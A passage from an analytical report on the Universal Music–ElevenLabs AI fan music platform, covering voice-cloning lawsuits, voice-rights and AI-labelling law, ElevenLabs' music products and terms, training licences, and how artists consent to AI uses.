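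Voice conversion alone can put the fan's voice or a second singer's voice on an existing performance, but it can't supply words that nobody has sung. Adding a name or translating the lyrics requires either a person to record a guide vocal, as happened with the Brenda Lee song, or a generator that sings from lyrics and a melody, like the cover systems described earlier. A spoken message needs only text-to-speech, which is ElevenLabs' original business.

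### ElevenLabs' record with voices

#### The Iconic Marketplace

In November 2025, ElevenLabs launched its Iconic Marketplace, where companies can request the use of famous voices. The person or estate must approve each use before ElevenLabs generates any audio. The marketplace offers the voices of Michael Caine and, through their estates, the writer Maya Angelou and the mathematician Alan Turing. In its announcement, ElevenLabs presented the marketplace as an answer to "a key ethical challenge" in AI media.

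Approving each use is practical when the customers are companies with a few projects, but it would not be for fans. If 100,000 fans each made one ten-second clip, the artist would need almost 280 hours to listen to every clip. A fan feature would therefore need limits that the artist sets in advance, such as permitted songs, names or languages.

Universal had already made an agreement in 2024 with SoundLabs, a company founded by the electronic musician BT, for MicDrop, the voice plug-in used on the Brenda Lee song. Rolling Stone India's *The World's Largest Music Company Is Helping Musicians Make Their Own AI* reported that artists would supply the recordings for their own voice models. Sound On Sound's *SoundLabs & Universal announce MicDrop AI project* said artists would keep control over ownership and have full approval of the output. Universal offered MicDrop to artists and producers,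 who make a few recordings and can reject the bad ones, whereas opening a voice model to fans means giving up some of that control.

The Next Web's *ElevenLabs signs its first major-label deal* called vocal experiences from a voice-cloning company "specifically uncomfortable" for an industry that had fought to control voice cloning. In 2023 Universal got an AI-generated imitation of two of its artists removed from streaming services. According to the article, a label would rather have synthetic vocals under licence, with consent and payment, than as unlicensed viral tracks. That is plausible for the label, but a singer may prefer that no synthetic version exist at all.

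#### The voice actors' suit

Voice actors Vacker and Boyett sued ElevenLabs in Delaware in August 2024, alleging that it had cloned their voices from their audiobook narrations to make two default voices, "Bella" and "Adam". An author, a publisher and another plaintiff joined them. The claims covered misappropriation, the right of publicity and breaches of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law that forbids breaking copy protection and removing copyright information.

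The two sides in *Vacker v. Eleven Labs* told the judge in August 2025 that they had settled after mediation, though reports often date the settlement to November, when they formally ended the case. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Parties in Vacker v. Eleven Labs tell judge they've reached a settlement* (2025) called it the first settlement in any of 48 copyright suits against AI companies. Under the *Joint Stipulation of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2025), the plaintiffs cannot bring the same claims again, and each side pays its own legal costs. The settlement terms are confidential, and no court decided whether ElevenLabs had done anything wrong.

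#### The Illinois class action

Seven journalists and audiobook narrators filed the second suit on 11 May 2026 in federal court in Illinois. They include Carol Marin, a broadcaster for five decades, and Yohance Lacour, whose podcast won a Pulitzer Prize. Capitol News Illinois reported that the same law firm's suits named Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft, among others, as well as ElevenLabs.

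The case rests mainly on Illinois' Biometric Information Privacy Act, which requires a company to give written notice and get a written release before it collects a voiceprint. Loevy & Loevy's *Eleven Labs BIPA Complaint* (2026) alleges that ElevenLabs extracted voiceprints from published recordings without doing either, and that these voiceprints are now embedded in its speech models. The lawyers argue that the Iconic Marketplace shows ElevenLabs knows how to ask for consent but does so only for celebrities.

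The Act allows $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one. The plaintiffs claim under five of its subsections and argue that damages are due separately for each. If they won on every point, one person could receive up to $25,000, and a class of 1,000 people could receive up to $25 million. A company with over $500 million in annual recurring revenue could afford that, although the class could be far larger.

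The plaintiffs also want the court to order ElevenLabs to destroy or retrain the models that contain their voiceprints. Such an order could matter more to Universal than the money. If the fan platform's vocal feature used one of those models, it could interrupt the feature even if every participating singer had consented. Neither company has disclosed which models the platform will use.

These are allegations, and the central technical question is open to dispute. ElevenLabs may argue that a model trained on thousands of speakers contains general patterns of speech and no identifiable person's voiceprint. Google and Meta have asked federal judges to dismiss similar suits by book narrators and others, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026). Music Business Worldwide described the ElevenLabs case as live on 10 September, and no ruling or settlement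 appears to have been reported since.

The Act also matters for fans. If Anna lived in Illinois and the platform made a model of her voice, ElevenLabs would probably need her written release before processing any samples of it.

### What listeners want

Universal has surveyed American music fans about what they want from AI, and its chief digital officer, Michael Nash, described some of the results on the October 2025 earnings call. He said half of music consumers were "very interested" in AI in connection with their music. They wanted better discovery, playlists and recommendations, and "artist simulation" ranked lowest. Universal does not appear to have published the sample size, questions or method, so the figures are hard to assess.

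This result may not count against a feature that imitates singers. Nash immediately explained "artist simulation" as "what we would call fake artists" and talked about novelty acts that win a few headlines, which sounds like invented performers with AI-generated songs. If the survey question meant the same thing, the result does not bear directly on any of the five readings, because each starts from a real artist whom the fan already likes.

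If the question also covered imitations of real singers, the result would count most against the sung name, the spoken message and the change of singer. A translated song might do better, since the artist has already recorded it and fans may value understanding the words. The result would not count against putting the fan's own voice in the song, because there the software simulates the fan.

Artist simulation's low ranking also doesn't necessarily mean low demand. Nash gave no percentage for it, and an option can come last in a list and still attract many people. A paid feature doesn't need to appeal to the average listener. On the same call, Nash put the market for a more expensive "super-premium" subscription at 20% or more of subscribers, and a birthday song from a favourite singer could sell well to that group even if most people didn't want one.

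Universal also had a reason to present the results as it did, because invented AI artists compete with the ones it represents. Лубнина cites a separate survey by Milton Partners, in which 40% of Generation Z respondents in the United States and Britain said that AI music had no place on streaming services. Her article gives no sample size or method either. This finding does not necessarily contradict Nash's 50%, since someone can want AI to improve their playlists without wanting AI songs in them.

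The Milton Partners question was about streaming services in general. A fan who objects to synthetic songs appearing beside human ones might not mind one made as a private joke for a friend, so the survey is probably a better reason for caution about distributing such songs widely than about making them. Neither survey measured how fans would react to a licensed imitation of a singer they love. The best evidence will be what fans pay for once Spotify or ElevenLabs opens its service.

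### Voice rights in the United States

A New York case shows how the limits of copyright apply to cloned voices. Voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage sued Lovo, an AI voice company, for selling what they said were clones of their voices (Oetken, *Opinion and Order*, 2025). Skadden's *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning* (2025) explains that the court dismissed their copyright claims over the cloned output because copyright does not cover a new recording that only imitates an old one. The judge also dismissed the claim about training on their recordings, but let the actors try again with more facts.

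Their claims under New York's right-of-publicity law survived. For an American singer, then, the main protection comes from the states, and it varies.

#### Tennessee's ELVIS Act

One of the clearest laws is Tennessee's ELVIS Act (the Ensuring Likeness, Voice and Image Security Act), in force since 1 July 2024. It protects a person's voice and expressly includes simulations of it. It also applies to companies that provide a tool whose primary purpose is to produce people's voices or likenesses without authorisation. The provider of a general music generator could argue that imitation is not the tool's primary purpose, but that argument would be harder to make for a feature that exists only to copy voices and lets users copy people who have not agreed.

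The Act also lets a record company sue on behalf of an artist signed exclusively to it. Universal can therefore sue over unauthorised copies of its exclusive artists' voices, but this power does not in itself let it authorise copies. Protection continues after death, so an estate can license a dead singer's voice or refuse.

Since 2025, California, where Universal has offices, has restricted contract clauses that let a company use a digital replica in place of work the performer would have done in person. Such a clause can be unenforceable if it doesn't describe the intended uses reasonably specifically and the performer had no lawyer or union in the negotiations. An old "name and likeness" clause would be a weak basis for a fan voice feature there, although most successful artists do have lawyers.

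#### Cases against AI companies

Several pending suits will test how far voice rights reach. In October 2026, a California judge let David Greene, a former host at the US radio network NPR, pursue claims against Google over an AI voice in its NotebookLM research tool, according to *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* (Coats, 2026). Google had argued that the complaint should be dismissed at the outset. The judge did not decide whether the voice was a copy of Greene's.

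The songwriter Jason Isbell is leading a class action against Suno over artists' likenesses. Klein (2026) reported in *Suno Asks Judge to Dismiss Isbell Likeness Suit, Citing First Amendment* that Suno argues using an artist's name to describe a style is protected speech. The owners of Elvis Presley's and Eminem's music rights have filed separate suits against Suno that include voice and likeness claims. They are seeking hundreds of millions of dollars in damages, according to Law360's *Suno Accused Of 'Breathtaking' Elvis, Eminem IP Infringement*.

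The ElevenLabs platform would not need Suno's argument for participating artists, because it would have their permission. It might need the argument for other artists if fans could ask it to imitate any singer by name. The easy solution is to let fans choose only from voices that the singers have approved.

#### The NO FAKES bill

The NO FAKES Act would make this less uneven by giving everyone a federal right over their voice and visual likeness. It would make people and companies liable for distributing unauthorised AI replicas, and online services liable for hosting replicas they know the person did not consent to, according to S&P Global (2026). The bill includes exceptions for free speech, and the 2026 text adds one for non-profit libraries, archives and educational institutions, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*.

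The bill has support from Hollywood, the record industry and some large technology companies. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June 2026, according to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026). Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that Blackburn, one of the bill's sponsors, tried to pass it in the full Senate on 30 September, but her fellow Republican Ted Cruz blocked it. It does not appear to have passed since, and the House of Representatives would also have to approve it.

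The bill would probably help the platform more than hinder it. Using a voice with consent would remain legal, while unlicensed competitors would face a clearer risk. The bill's effect would depend partly on its rules for valid consent. The 2025 version required a licence from a living adult to be in writing, to describe the intended uses in reasonable detail and to last no more than ten years. Rules like those would make it hard for a label to rely on a vague permission in an old recording contract.

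### Labelling synthetic voices in the European Union

If the platform opens in the European Union, it will have to meet transparency duties under the EU's AI Act as well as obtain consent. The Next Web pointed out that these duties apply to services that generate the voices of identifiable people, even if they have fully cleared the rights.

Article 50 of the Act requires the provider of a system that generates synthetic audio to mark the output in a form that software can detect, for instance with an inaudible watermark. It also requires anyone who uses an AI system to make a "deep fake" to disclose that the content is artificial. The Act defines a deep fake as AI-made or AI-altered content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. A convincing greeting in a singer's voice fits that definition well, and a song in which Anna's own voice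 replaces the star's might too.

The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for both duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the marking duty until 2 February 2027, but only for systems on the market before August 2026. The fan platform is a new service, although ElevenLabs might argue that an older model inside it qualifies for the delay. The delay would make no difference if the platform opens after February 2027, which seems likely given the pace of Universal's other licensees.

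Anna would usually not have to disclose anything, because the Act exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. The platform would still have to mark her file. If she sends the song to a friend who posts it without explanation, the watermark may be the only sign that the singer never recorded it.

The Act relaxes the disclosure duty for obviously artistic or satirical works, so that a notice need not spoil the work. A line in the track's description might be enough for a translated ballad. A spoken message would be less likely to qualify, because it is less obviously a work of art and a listener could more easily mistake it for a real recording.

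## ElevenLabs' existing music products and the separate platform

ElevenLabs already sells AI music in several forms, and users can remix songs in its ElevenMusic app. Universal and ElevenLabs promised that the fan platform would be "distinct and offered separately" from the existing products. They did not say whether that meant a new app, different songs or a new AI model.

### The names

"Eleven Music" (two words) is ElevenLabs' AI model for generating music, and "ElevenMusic" (one word) is its consumer app, although ElevenLabs (2026) used both spellings for the app in its App Store listing. Music Business Worldwide dated ElevenMusic to August 2025, but that is when the model came out. The app appeared in April 2026.

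*ElevenMusic vs. music in ElevenCreative* (White, 2026) explains to customers how the two services currently differ. ElevenMusic is for people who want to make, discover, remix and share songs. ElevenCreative is a separate service for creators and businesses that need music to publish or license, such as the soundtrack to an advert. Both use the same technology, which developers can access through the Music API, part of a wider set of developer tools called ElevenAPI.

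The companies did not mention ElevenCreative in their announcement. But they introduced their list of existing products with the word "include", which suggests the list may be incomplete, so the fan platform is presumably separate from ElevenCreative too.

### From background music to fan remixes

ElevenLabs released the first version of the model on 5 August 2025. Billboard obtained an email in which the publisher Kobalt told its songwriters that the idea was to "help power a scalable, AI-driven production music library". Production music is pre-cleared music that companies use in adverts and videos. The email listed background music for brands, novelty songs and music for social media posts as likely uses, and assured songwriters that the model was not meant to replace the traditional uses of their work.

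ElevenLabs' (2025) public pitch was already broader, with a press release that named "everyday users" alongside businesses, creators and artists. The turn toward consumers in 2026 therefore probably surprised songwriters who had read Kobalt's email more than it surprised the public.

ElevenMusic reached the App Store on 1 April 2026 and launched fully at the end of the month, according to Music Business Worldwide's *ElevenLabs officially launches ElevenMusic as AI music creation and streaming platform*. Alongside it, ElevenLabs released *Eleven Album Vol. 2*, an eight-track album designed for users to remix. An earlier volume, released in January, featured Art Garfunkel and Liza Minnelli. Billboard called the service a significant shift in ElevenLabs' business plan because the company was now pursuing ordinary music fans. ElevenLabs had started to call its product a "fan engagement layer",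 which is similar to how Universal describes its new platform with ElevenLabs.

Version 2 of ElevenLabs' music model reached the API in June, and *Introducing Music v2.5, our best music model yet* (Mulliner, 2026) announced the current version on 11 September, one day after the Universal agreement.

Staniszewski avoided the question when asked in August 2025 whether ElevenLabs was negotiating with the three major labels, but said he "would love to work with" them.

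### The Music API

The Music API lets a company build music generation into its own software. A video-editing app, for instance, could offer a button that generates a soundtrack. The app sends ElevenLabs a request and gets back three seconds to ten minutes of audio.

The request can be a written prompt of up to 4,100 characters, according to ElevenLabs' *Create composition plan*. A developer who wants more control can send a composition plan instead. ElevenLabs' *Composition plans* describes this as an ordered list of up to 30 "chunks", each lasting 3 to 120 seconds and usually corresponding to a section such as a verse. Each chunk has its own lyrics, up to 50 styles to include and up to 50 to avoid.

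For a 50-second song, the plan might ask for a 20-second verse with soft vocals, a 20-second chorus with a full band and a 10-second fade-out. The first chunk matters most because its styles set the tone for the whole song. The lyrics can be in any language, but the styles have to be in English. If a developer puts copyrighted material in the styles, the API returns an error and suggests an alternative.

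#### Editing an existing song

To edit a song, the developer stores it with ElevenLabs and writes a new plan that refers to parts of it. ElevenLabs' *Music inpainting* describes two ways of doing this:

- **Keeping a slice.** The chosen part goes into the new song unchanged. In one of the company's examples, the developer keeps the first 50 seconds of a film trailer's music and generates a new ten-second ending with different words.
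- **Using a slice as a guide.** The model generates new audio that resembles a slice of up to 30 seconds, and the developer chooses one of four levels of resemblance.

Keeping a slice could produce a simple remix, because part of the original recording survives. Using a slice to guide new audio is closer to a new interpretation. ElevenLabs promises only that the new audio will stay close to the original's "musical characteristics". It doesn't say these include the melody, and if the melody changes too much, the result would hardly count as a cover.

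A mashup is harder to make because the slices in a plan play one after another, so a plan can't put song A's vocal over song B's backing. A developer would have to split both songs into stems, which is a separate function of the API, and combine the stems in other software. A plan could probably join part of song A to part of song B and generate a transition between them, because each slice refers to its own stored song.

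Most of the documented examples edit songs that the model generated. Only enterprise customers can upload music from elsewhere, according to ElevenLabs' *Upload Music*. The company checks every upload for copyright infringement and still charges half the price of the request if it detects any.

ElevenLabs already has some of the technology that a fan platform would need, but has deliberately barred its use on famous songs. It is unclear how well the technology would work on them, because the company has not published tests of how faithfully it preserves an uploaded song.

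#### The same model without code

ElevenCreative offers much of this in a web editor. Users can add or remove sections, rewrite the lyrics or type an instruction such as "Add a guitar solo after the second verse". They can also download a finished song whole, as separate vocals and instrumentals, or as stems.

ElevenLabs' *Music*, the guide to the editor, also describes Finetunes, which are versions of the model adjusted to a particular style. ElevenLabs provides some, and customers can make their own from original audio. Finetunes may matter for the fan platform because the same method could in principle give each participating artist a separate model.

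The other feature, Audio Reference, lets a user upload about 30 seconds of music to influence the instruments, tempo, mood and production of a new song. It does not copy the uploaded audio, and ElevenLabs screens each clip for copyright. One passage in the guide includes free users among those who can use the feature, but another restricts it to paid subscriptions.

#### Prices and permitted uses

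Version 2 of ElevenLabs Music costs $0.15 a minute through the API, according to The Decoder's *ElevenLabs Music v2 promises opera-to-metal transitions without losing musical coherence*. ElevenLabs cut its API prices for music by up to 50% when it introduced that version.

What customers may do with the music depends on their plan. ElevenLabs' *Music Terms* (2026), last updated on 9 October, sets these monthly limits:

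| Plan | Minutes generated | Minutes downloaded | Release on streaming services |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Free | 11 | None | No |
| Starter | 17 | 30 | No |
| Creator | 62 | 250 | Yes |
| Pro | 304 | 500 | Yes |
| Scale | 1,100 | 1,500 | Yes |
| Business | 4,800 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Enterprise | Custom | Custom | Yes |

The download limits are mostly higher than the generation limits, presumably because people download the same track more than once. API access starts with the Starter plan. Every plan allows most commercial uses, but only the top enterprise plan covers film, television, radio and larger video games. Free users must credit ElevenLabs.

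Some of these rules have loosened. In August 2025 the company also barred enterprise customers from putting the music on streaming services, Billboard reported.

Customers may not enter prompts that contain the name of any artist or songwriter, living or dead, the name of any label or publisher, the title of any song or album, or a substantial or distinctive part of a song's lyrics. They also may not ask for an imitation of a recording artist's voice that is likely to mislead people.

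ElevenLabs' *ElevenAPI Terms* (2026) forbids customers from reselling access to the music model without authorisation, and the music terms forbid them from building a library of generated music for others to reuse. To run its own fan remix service on the API, an outside company would therefore probably need special permission from ElevenLabs as well as licences for the songs.

### ElevenMusic

ElevenMusic is both a streaming service and a song generator. It runs on the web and on iPhones and requires a separate account. A user can start from a lyric, a melody or a mood, describe a song in words, or upload a track they have already produced. They can then edit the song section by section.

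ElevenLabs says in *Introducing ElevenMusic* that users can remix a track on the app by changing its genre, adjusting its tempo or reinterpreting it as "something new". They can publish the result on the app and earn royalties if enough people listen. Universal and ElevenLabs promise almost the same activities for the fan platform, along with mashups and the vocal feature.

The free plan allows five tracks a day and the Pro plan 400 a month, according to ElevenLabs' *Do I need to pay to use ElevenMusic?*. Pro costs $9.99 a month, or about 2.5 cents a track for users who use the full allowance. Free users can make about 150 tracks a month if they return daily, so Pro's appeal lies largely in extras such as stem separation and high-quality downloads. The limits were higher at launch, at seven tracks a day on the free plan and 500 a month on Pro, according to PYMNTS's *ElevenLabs Opened a Music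 Store While Taylor Swift Lawyered Up*. When Mulliner introduced version 2.5 in September, ElevenLabs also changed the rules on downloads and on users' rights in their tracks.

#### Whose songs are on the app

ElevenLabs launched ElevenMusic with more than 4,000 "independent and emerging artists", whom the launch post described as already "creating on the platform". ElevenLabs' *What is ElevenMusic?* states that every track on the app "is built on our Music model", although Billboard's description of the 4,000 as human artists whose music users could stream or remix suggests a catalogue of ordinary recordings.

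Most of the catalogue therefore seems to be music people made with ElevenLabs' own AI. The album made for remixing is at least a partial exception, because its executive producer, Roahn Hylton, said real artists made the songs and real singers performed the vocals.

ElevenMusic is a less useful precedent for the fan platform than it first appears. ElevenLabs can require users who publish the songs they generate on ElevenMusic to let others remix them. A Universal hit, however, may have four songwriters, three publishers and a singer with approval rights, none of whom were asked about AI remixes when the song was made.

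ElevenCreative also has a shop for user-made songs, ElevenLabs' *Music Marketplace*. Customers can buy a licence to an AI-generated song and remix it as often as they like while they have a paid subscription. Each remix keeps the restrictions of the original. For example, someone who buys a song for social media can't use a remix of it in a paid advert, and nobody may release either version on a streaming service. The fan platform could use the same rule, applying an artist's restrictions on a song to every version of it.

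### Training data and the independent licences

ElevenLabs describes the model behind ElevenMusic as "fully licensed" and, according to PYMNTS, says it trained on cleared content from the start. The company has named several of its licensing partners but has not disclosed which songs it used or how many.

The first model probably did not include music from Merlin or Kobalt, the two best-known partners, because the agreements ElevenLabs announced with them in August 2025 were for a later model, Eleven Music Pro. Merlin's members make up about 15% of the recorded music market, and Kobalt represents more than a million songs. ElevenLabs had developed the first model with an unnamed "range of partners". These may have included SourceAudio, which licenses production music and independent releases, and Landr, a music production and distribution company, since Billboard reported that both had already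 signed.

#### What Merlin and Kobalt licensed

Merlin's labels and Kobalt's songwriters could opt in to letting ElevenLabs train on their work in return for royalties. At first, a song was eligible only if Merlin members controlled the whole recording and Kobalt controlled the whole composition. This excluded a Kobalt writer's song if a Sony label released it, and a Merlin label's single if one of its writers was with another publisher. The pool of eligible music must therefore have been considerably smaller than either catalogue, even if everyone opted in.

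Kobalt's worldwide licence lasts two years. If it began when the companies announced it, it will end around August 2027, possibly within months of the fan platform's launch. The companies have not said what happens to a trained model if the licence ends.

Kobalt's email also listed safeguards. The model's output would contain no lyrics, song titles or names from the licensed catalogue and no "identifiable soundalikes". ElevenLabs would monitor use with watermarks and audio fingerprints. A source told Billboard that Merlin's safeguards were similar.

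#### What happened to Eleven Music Pro

ElevenLabs does not appear to have released a model called Eleven Music Pro. Version 2 may be the same project under another name, in which case it would include the music from Merlin and Kobalt. The company describes version 2 only as "built in partnership with artists, labels, and publishers".

Another partner, Believe, confirmed its licence on 30 April 2026. It said the same day that it and TuneCore would refuse to distribute AI tracks from unlicensed services, which gave ElevenLabs a commercial reason to sign. ElevenLabs' *Introducing Music v2* mentions the Believe agreement as part of a wider move toward licensed AI music, but does not say that the model was trained on Believe's catalogue. Version 2 was in the API by June, which left little time for such training unless ElevenLabs had received the catalogue before the announcement.

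The claim to be fully licensed is plausible given the number of agreements, but outsiders can't verify it from what the company has published. The claim is also limited, because a licence to train a model on a song doesn't necessarily let anyone remix it. Kobalt's safeguards suggest that its songwriters agreed that their songs would not be remixed. Universal's agreement concerns a different permission, for fans to rework particular songs.

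### What "distinct and offered separately" could mean

The companies' phrase could refer to four kinds of separation, and one does not imply another.

The announcement describes the platform as "offered separately," which makes little sense unless it is a different app or service. Fans will probably need a new account and may need a new subscription. People who pay for ElevenCreative already can't use that subscription on ElevenMusic.

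The new platform will probably have a different catalogue from ElevenMusic. It will offer music from participating artists and songwriters under Universal's licence, whereas ElevenLabs promotes ElevenMusic as "indie-first". But the announcement does not rule out independent artists joining the new platform. It also leaves open the possibility of Universal songs appearing on ElevenMusic later, as the agreement also provides for "additional products and fan experiences".

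The announcement does not support the idea that the separate platform will use a different model. ElevenMusic and ElevenCreative are separate products with separate accounts, but they run on the same model. Staniszewski said ElevenLabs would contribute "our AI models and products", which could easily mean the existing ones.

However, there are practical reasons to expect at least a modified version. The existing service blocks song titles and artists' names, and Kobalt's licence includes a promise that the output will not sound identifiably like someone else's work. But a fan who makes a new version of a Universal song wants it to be identifiable. ElevenLabs could keep one model and relax the filters for approved songs, or it could build a separate version for the platform. It rewrote its music terms in October, a month after the announcement, but kept the ban on names and titles, with no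 exception for Universal's artists.

**Different training data.** The announcement contains nothing on this. It does not say whether Universal's music will train any ElevenLabs model, for the platform or for anything else. At least three arrangements would fit its wording:

1. ElevenLabs uses its existing model, and a Universal song serves only as the input when a fan asks for a new version.
2. ElevenLabs trains a model on participating artists' music and uses it only on the fan platform.
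3. Universal's music helps to train ElevenLabs' next general model, which also powers the Music API and ElevenMusic.

Fans might not notice any difference between these arrangements, but artists would have good reason to care. Under the third, a singer who agreed to let fans remix one album might also help an advertising agency generate a jingle. She could withdraw the album from the app, but the model would already have been trained on it. "Offered separately" would still be accurate, because it describes how ElevenLabs sells the products.

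The first arrangement seems the easiest to agree on because it requires the least from artists. But it may not work as well for covers and voices, and ElevenLabs has an obvious interest in training on the world's largest music catalogue. The phrase "built on licensed music" doesn't settle the question, for the reasons given earlier.

Other companies have been more specific about their training data. Music Business Worldwide reported that when Suno launched its v6 models, the day before the ElevenLabs agreement, its chief product officer, Jack Brody, confirmed that their training data contained no recordings from Universal or Sony. Campbell reported that Universal and Sony still filed their second suit against Suno, over v6, later that month. Such statements do not always settle disputes, but they give artists something to hold a company to.

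A separate platform may also suit both companies commercially. Universal can set rules for its stars without changing what ElevenLabs' business customers do, and ElevenLabs can keep selling music that advertisers may use freely. Kobalt's licence entitles it to terms as good as those of other publishers and labels, so a separate product might make it easier to pay Universal on a different basis.

The table compares the three products on what the companies have disclosed, with inferences marked as such.

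| | Music API | ElevenMusic | Fan platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Developers and businesses | Listeners and amateur or independent musicians | Fans |
| Starting material | A prompt or composition plan; stored songs; uploads for enterprise customers | A prompt, lyric, melody or mood; the user's own track; a track on the app | Existing music by participating artists |
| Output | New songs, edited sections and stems | Original songs and remixes | Remixes, mashups, new interpretations and vocal experiences |
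| Licensed music | Independent music for training, in undisclosed amounts | The same model, plus tracks that artists publish on the app | Universal's, for fans to rework; use in training not disclosed |
| Known restrictions | No artist names or song titles in prompts; limits on resale and, by plan, on commercial use | Daily or monthly track limits; some features only on Pro | None published; probably limits on songs and uses |

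### Turning a Universal song into a bossa nova

A fan who loves a pop song that Universal both released and publishes might want to hear it as a bossa nova, a quiet Brazilian style built on syncopated guitar.

On ElevenCreative, a fan can't ask for a song by name because the terms forbid titles and artists' names. Pasting in the chorus would break the rule on lyrics. The fan could upload 30 seconds of the record as an Audio Reference, but the copyright screening would probably reject it.

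Even if the clip got through, this fan would not get the same tune in a new style, because Audio Reference takes the clip's instruments, mood and production but leaves out the tune. ElevenLabs warns that the feature "is not a remixing or genre-transfer tool" and may be unreliable when the request is very different from the clip, such as a rap based on a jazz recording.

An enterprise customer using the API could get closer by uploading the song, using slices of it as a guide and setting the style to bossa nova. But ElevenLabs inspects those uploads too, and its terms require customers to have all the necessary rights. An advertising agency might buy those rights from Universal, but ElevenLabs has not published a procedure for getting a licensed song past the inspection.

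ElevenMusic users can change the genre of the app's own tracks, or of tracks they produced and uploaded themselves, by asking for a bossa nova version, for example. A Universal hit fits neither category, and Universal is not known to have licensed its songs to the app. A fan could still ask for a different bossa nova song on the same theme, such as a summer romance.

The companies' description of the fan platform is the only one of the three that fits the request. The phrase "new track interpretations" probably covers a bossa nova version. To make one, this fan would still need the artist and songwriters to take part and controls that allow it. With a text box, the fan could ask for bossa nova. If the platform offers only a menu of approved styles and the singer dislikes bossa nova, the fan may have to choose another style, such as reggae.

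## How artists and songwriters take part

Universal and ElevenLabs promise fans music from "participating artists and songwriters" on a platform built on "artist participation". Neither phrase makes clear whether singers must opt in or are included unless they opt out. A singer might also count as participating because her record contract lets the label decide.

Most journalists, including those at The Next Web and ArtistDirect, assumed that artists have to opt in, but gave no source beyond the announcement. Universal had used the same "participating" phrase in May for its Spotify licence, and *Spotify and UMG Sign Licensing Deal to Allow for AI-Generated Covers* (Graves, 2026) described the artists' choice there as "to opt out or participate". Most of what fans will do on the ElevenLabs platform will probably require opt-in, because promises Universal has made elsewhere suggest it. But those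 promises have gaps, and the word "opt-in" can leave it unclear who makes the choice.

### Opt-in, opt-out and consent by contract

An opt-out service includes artists who don't reply, while an opt-in service leaves them out. This matters because many people never answer. Suppose Universal writes to 100 singers about the platform, and 40 agree, 15 refuse and 45 don't reply, perhaps because the email went to a former manager. An opt-in service would launch with 40 singers and an opt-out service with 85.

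With consent by contract, Universal doesn't have to write to anyone, because each singer has already signed a contract, perhaps decades ago, that lets the label license her recordings for new uses. All 100 singers would be included except those whose contracts give them a veto.

A single deal can combine these arrangements. Interspace Music's *Every AI Music Licensing Deal in 2026 Is Opt-In* (2026) describes all such deals as opt-in but notes that the rightsholder often makes the choice. A label can opt in to a deal with an AI company and include its whole roster without asking the artists. A singer on that roster probably would not call the deal opt-in, even though the label would.

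Artists' organisations say that something like this is already happening. In June 2026 a coalition published an open letter, the European Music Managers Alliance's *Artists And Songwriters Must Not Be Pressured Into AI Deals*. It says major labels and publishers have sent artists and songwriters letters telling them that "they will be opted in to AI-related uses by default". The coalition did not name the companies, quote the letters or estimate how many people had received one, so it is hard to tell how common the practice is or whether Universal is involved. But the 31 original signatories and those that have joined since include managers' associations whose members would see such letters.

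Contract terms are better documented. *Labels are quietly adding AI training rights to record contracts* (Wieduwilt, 2026) summarises a Billboard investigation that named three companies. B1 Recordings, which Sony owns, gave itself "unlimited, exclusive rights" to use recordings in generative AI systems. BMG's German distribution contract contains an "AI Right". Believe's distribution agreement of October 2025 lets it license music to "research, train, develop and test gen AI models". Believe is also one of ElevenLabs' licensing partners, so some musicians may have agreed to let ElevenLabs train a model on their music by accepting their distributor's terms, unless Believe asked them separately.

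Artists can negotiate some control over how AI uses their music. The manager Jimmy Hession objected to B1's clause and won his client Paul Harris the right to approve individual AI uses. That right does not apply if Sony licenses "all or a significant portion" of its catalogue in one deal. AI companies usually want music in bulk, so this exception could apply more often than the right does.

The three contracts show what the industry now asks for, but none of them is Universal's, so a Universal artist would have to check her own contract.

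### Five separate permissions

A singer who says yes to "AI" could be agreeing to very different things. The law firm Venable's *From Litigation to Deals* (2026) separates permission to train a model, permission for what users do with the output, and rules on what users can ask the system for. The firm adds that permission for one product does not necessarily extend to another. The fan platform could involve at least five permissions, and some are much easier to take back than others.

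#### Training a model

An artist could limit this permission to certain songs, one model or a fixed number of years. Withdrawing it is difficult because training adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside the model, and each song changes many of them slightly. The finished model has no file containing the artist's album, so if ElevenLabs deleted its copy of the recordings, the model would behave exactly as before.

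A company can retrain the model without an artist's songs, which is slow and expensive. It can also retire the model, or block requests for the artist's style, which hides the artist's influence without removing it. Researchers are developing "machine unlearning", a set of methods for removing the effect of particular data without retraining from scratch, but it is hard to prove that no effect remains.

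Contracts can lengthen the delay. The Trichordist's *The AI “License” That Isn’t*, a checklist from a musicians' rights blog, considers a licence that requires the company to retrain only twice a year. If ElevenLabs retrained every January and July under such a licence, a singer who withdrew in February would stay in the model until July, or longer if customers could keep using the old version.

Removing an artist would be easier if ElevenLabs makes a small add-on model for each one, as it already does for musical styles. It could then delete one singer's add-on in an afternoon. The large model underneath might still contain other artists' work, but it would not contain hers if it was never trained on her recordings.

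#### Remixing a recording

This permission is easier to limit. A singer could offer one single but not the album, or let fans replace the drums but not change her vocal. She could also set a range of speeds or exclude some genres.

Withdrawing a song from future remixing is also easy, because the platform can remove it from the selection. Remixes that fans have already made are harder to deal with. The service could leave them up, stop other people from playing them or delete them, and a fan who spent a weekend on one, or paid for it, may feel cheated. The terms need to settle this before launch, because artists and fans will each assume that the answer favours them.

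#### Altering a composition

A songwriter might accept a reggae version of a song but refuse any change to the lyrics.

Udio's planned fan app goes further, with a mode called Reimagine that will keep a song's lyrics and replace all of its music, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Udio’s licensed AI music app will be called Starstruck*. If different people wrote the words and the tune, fans will be using the lyricist's work and discarding the composer's. Both usually own a share of the whole song, so the composer may still have a right to refuse, and may have a better reason to than the lyricist.

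Withdrawal works as it does for a remix, except that a song with four writers has four people who might change their minds.

#### Copying a voice

Udio plans to limit what a copied voice can sing. Starstruck's Create mode will let fans write lyrics for a chosen artist's voice, within rules on topic, language and style.

If a singer withdraws, deleting her voice model does not remove the clips fans have already made, and she may care more about the clips than about the model.

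#### Use beside other artists

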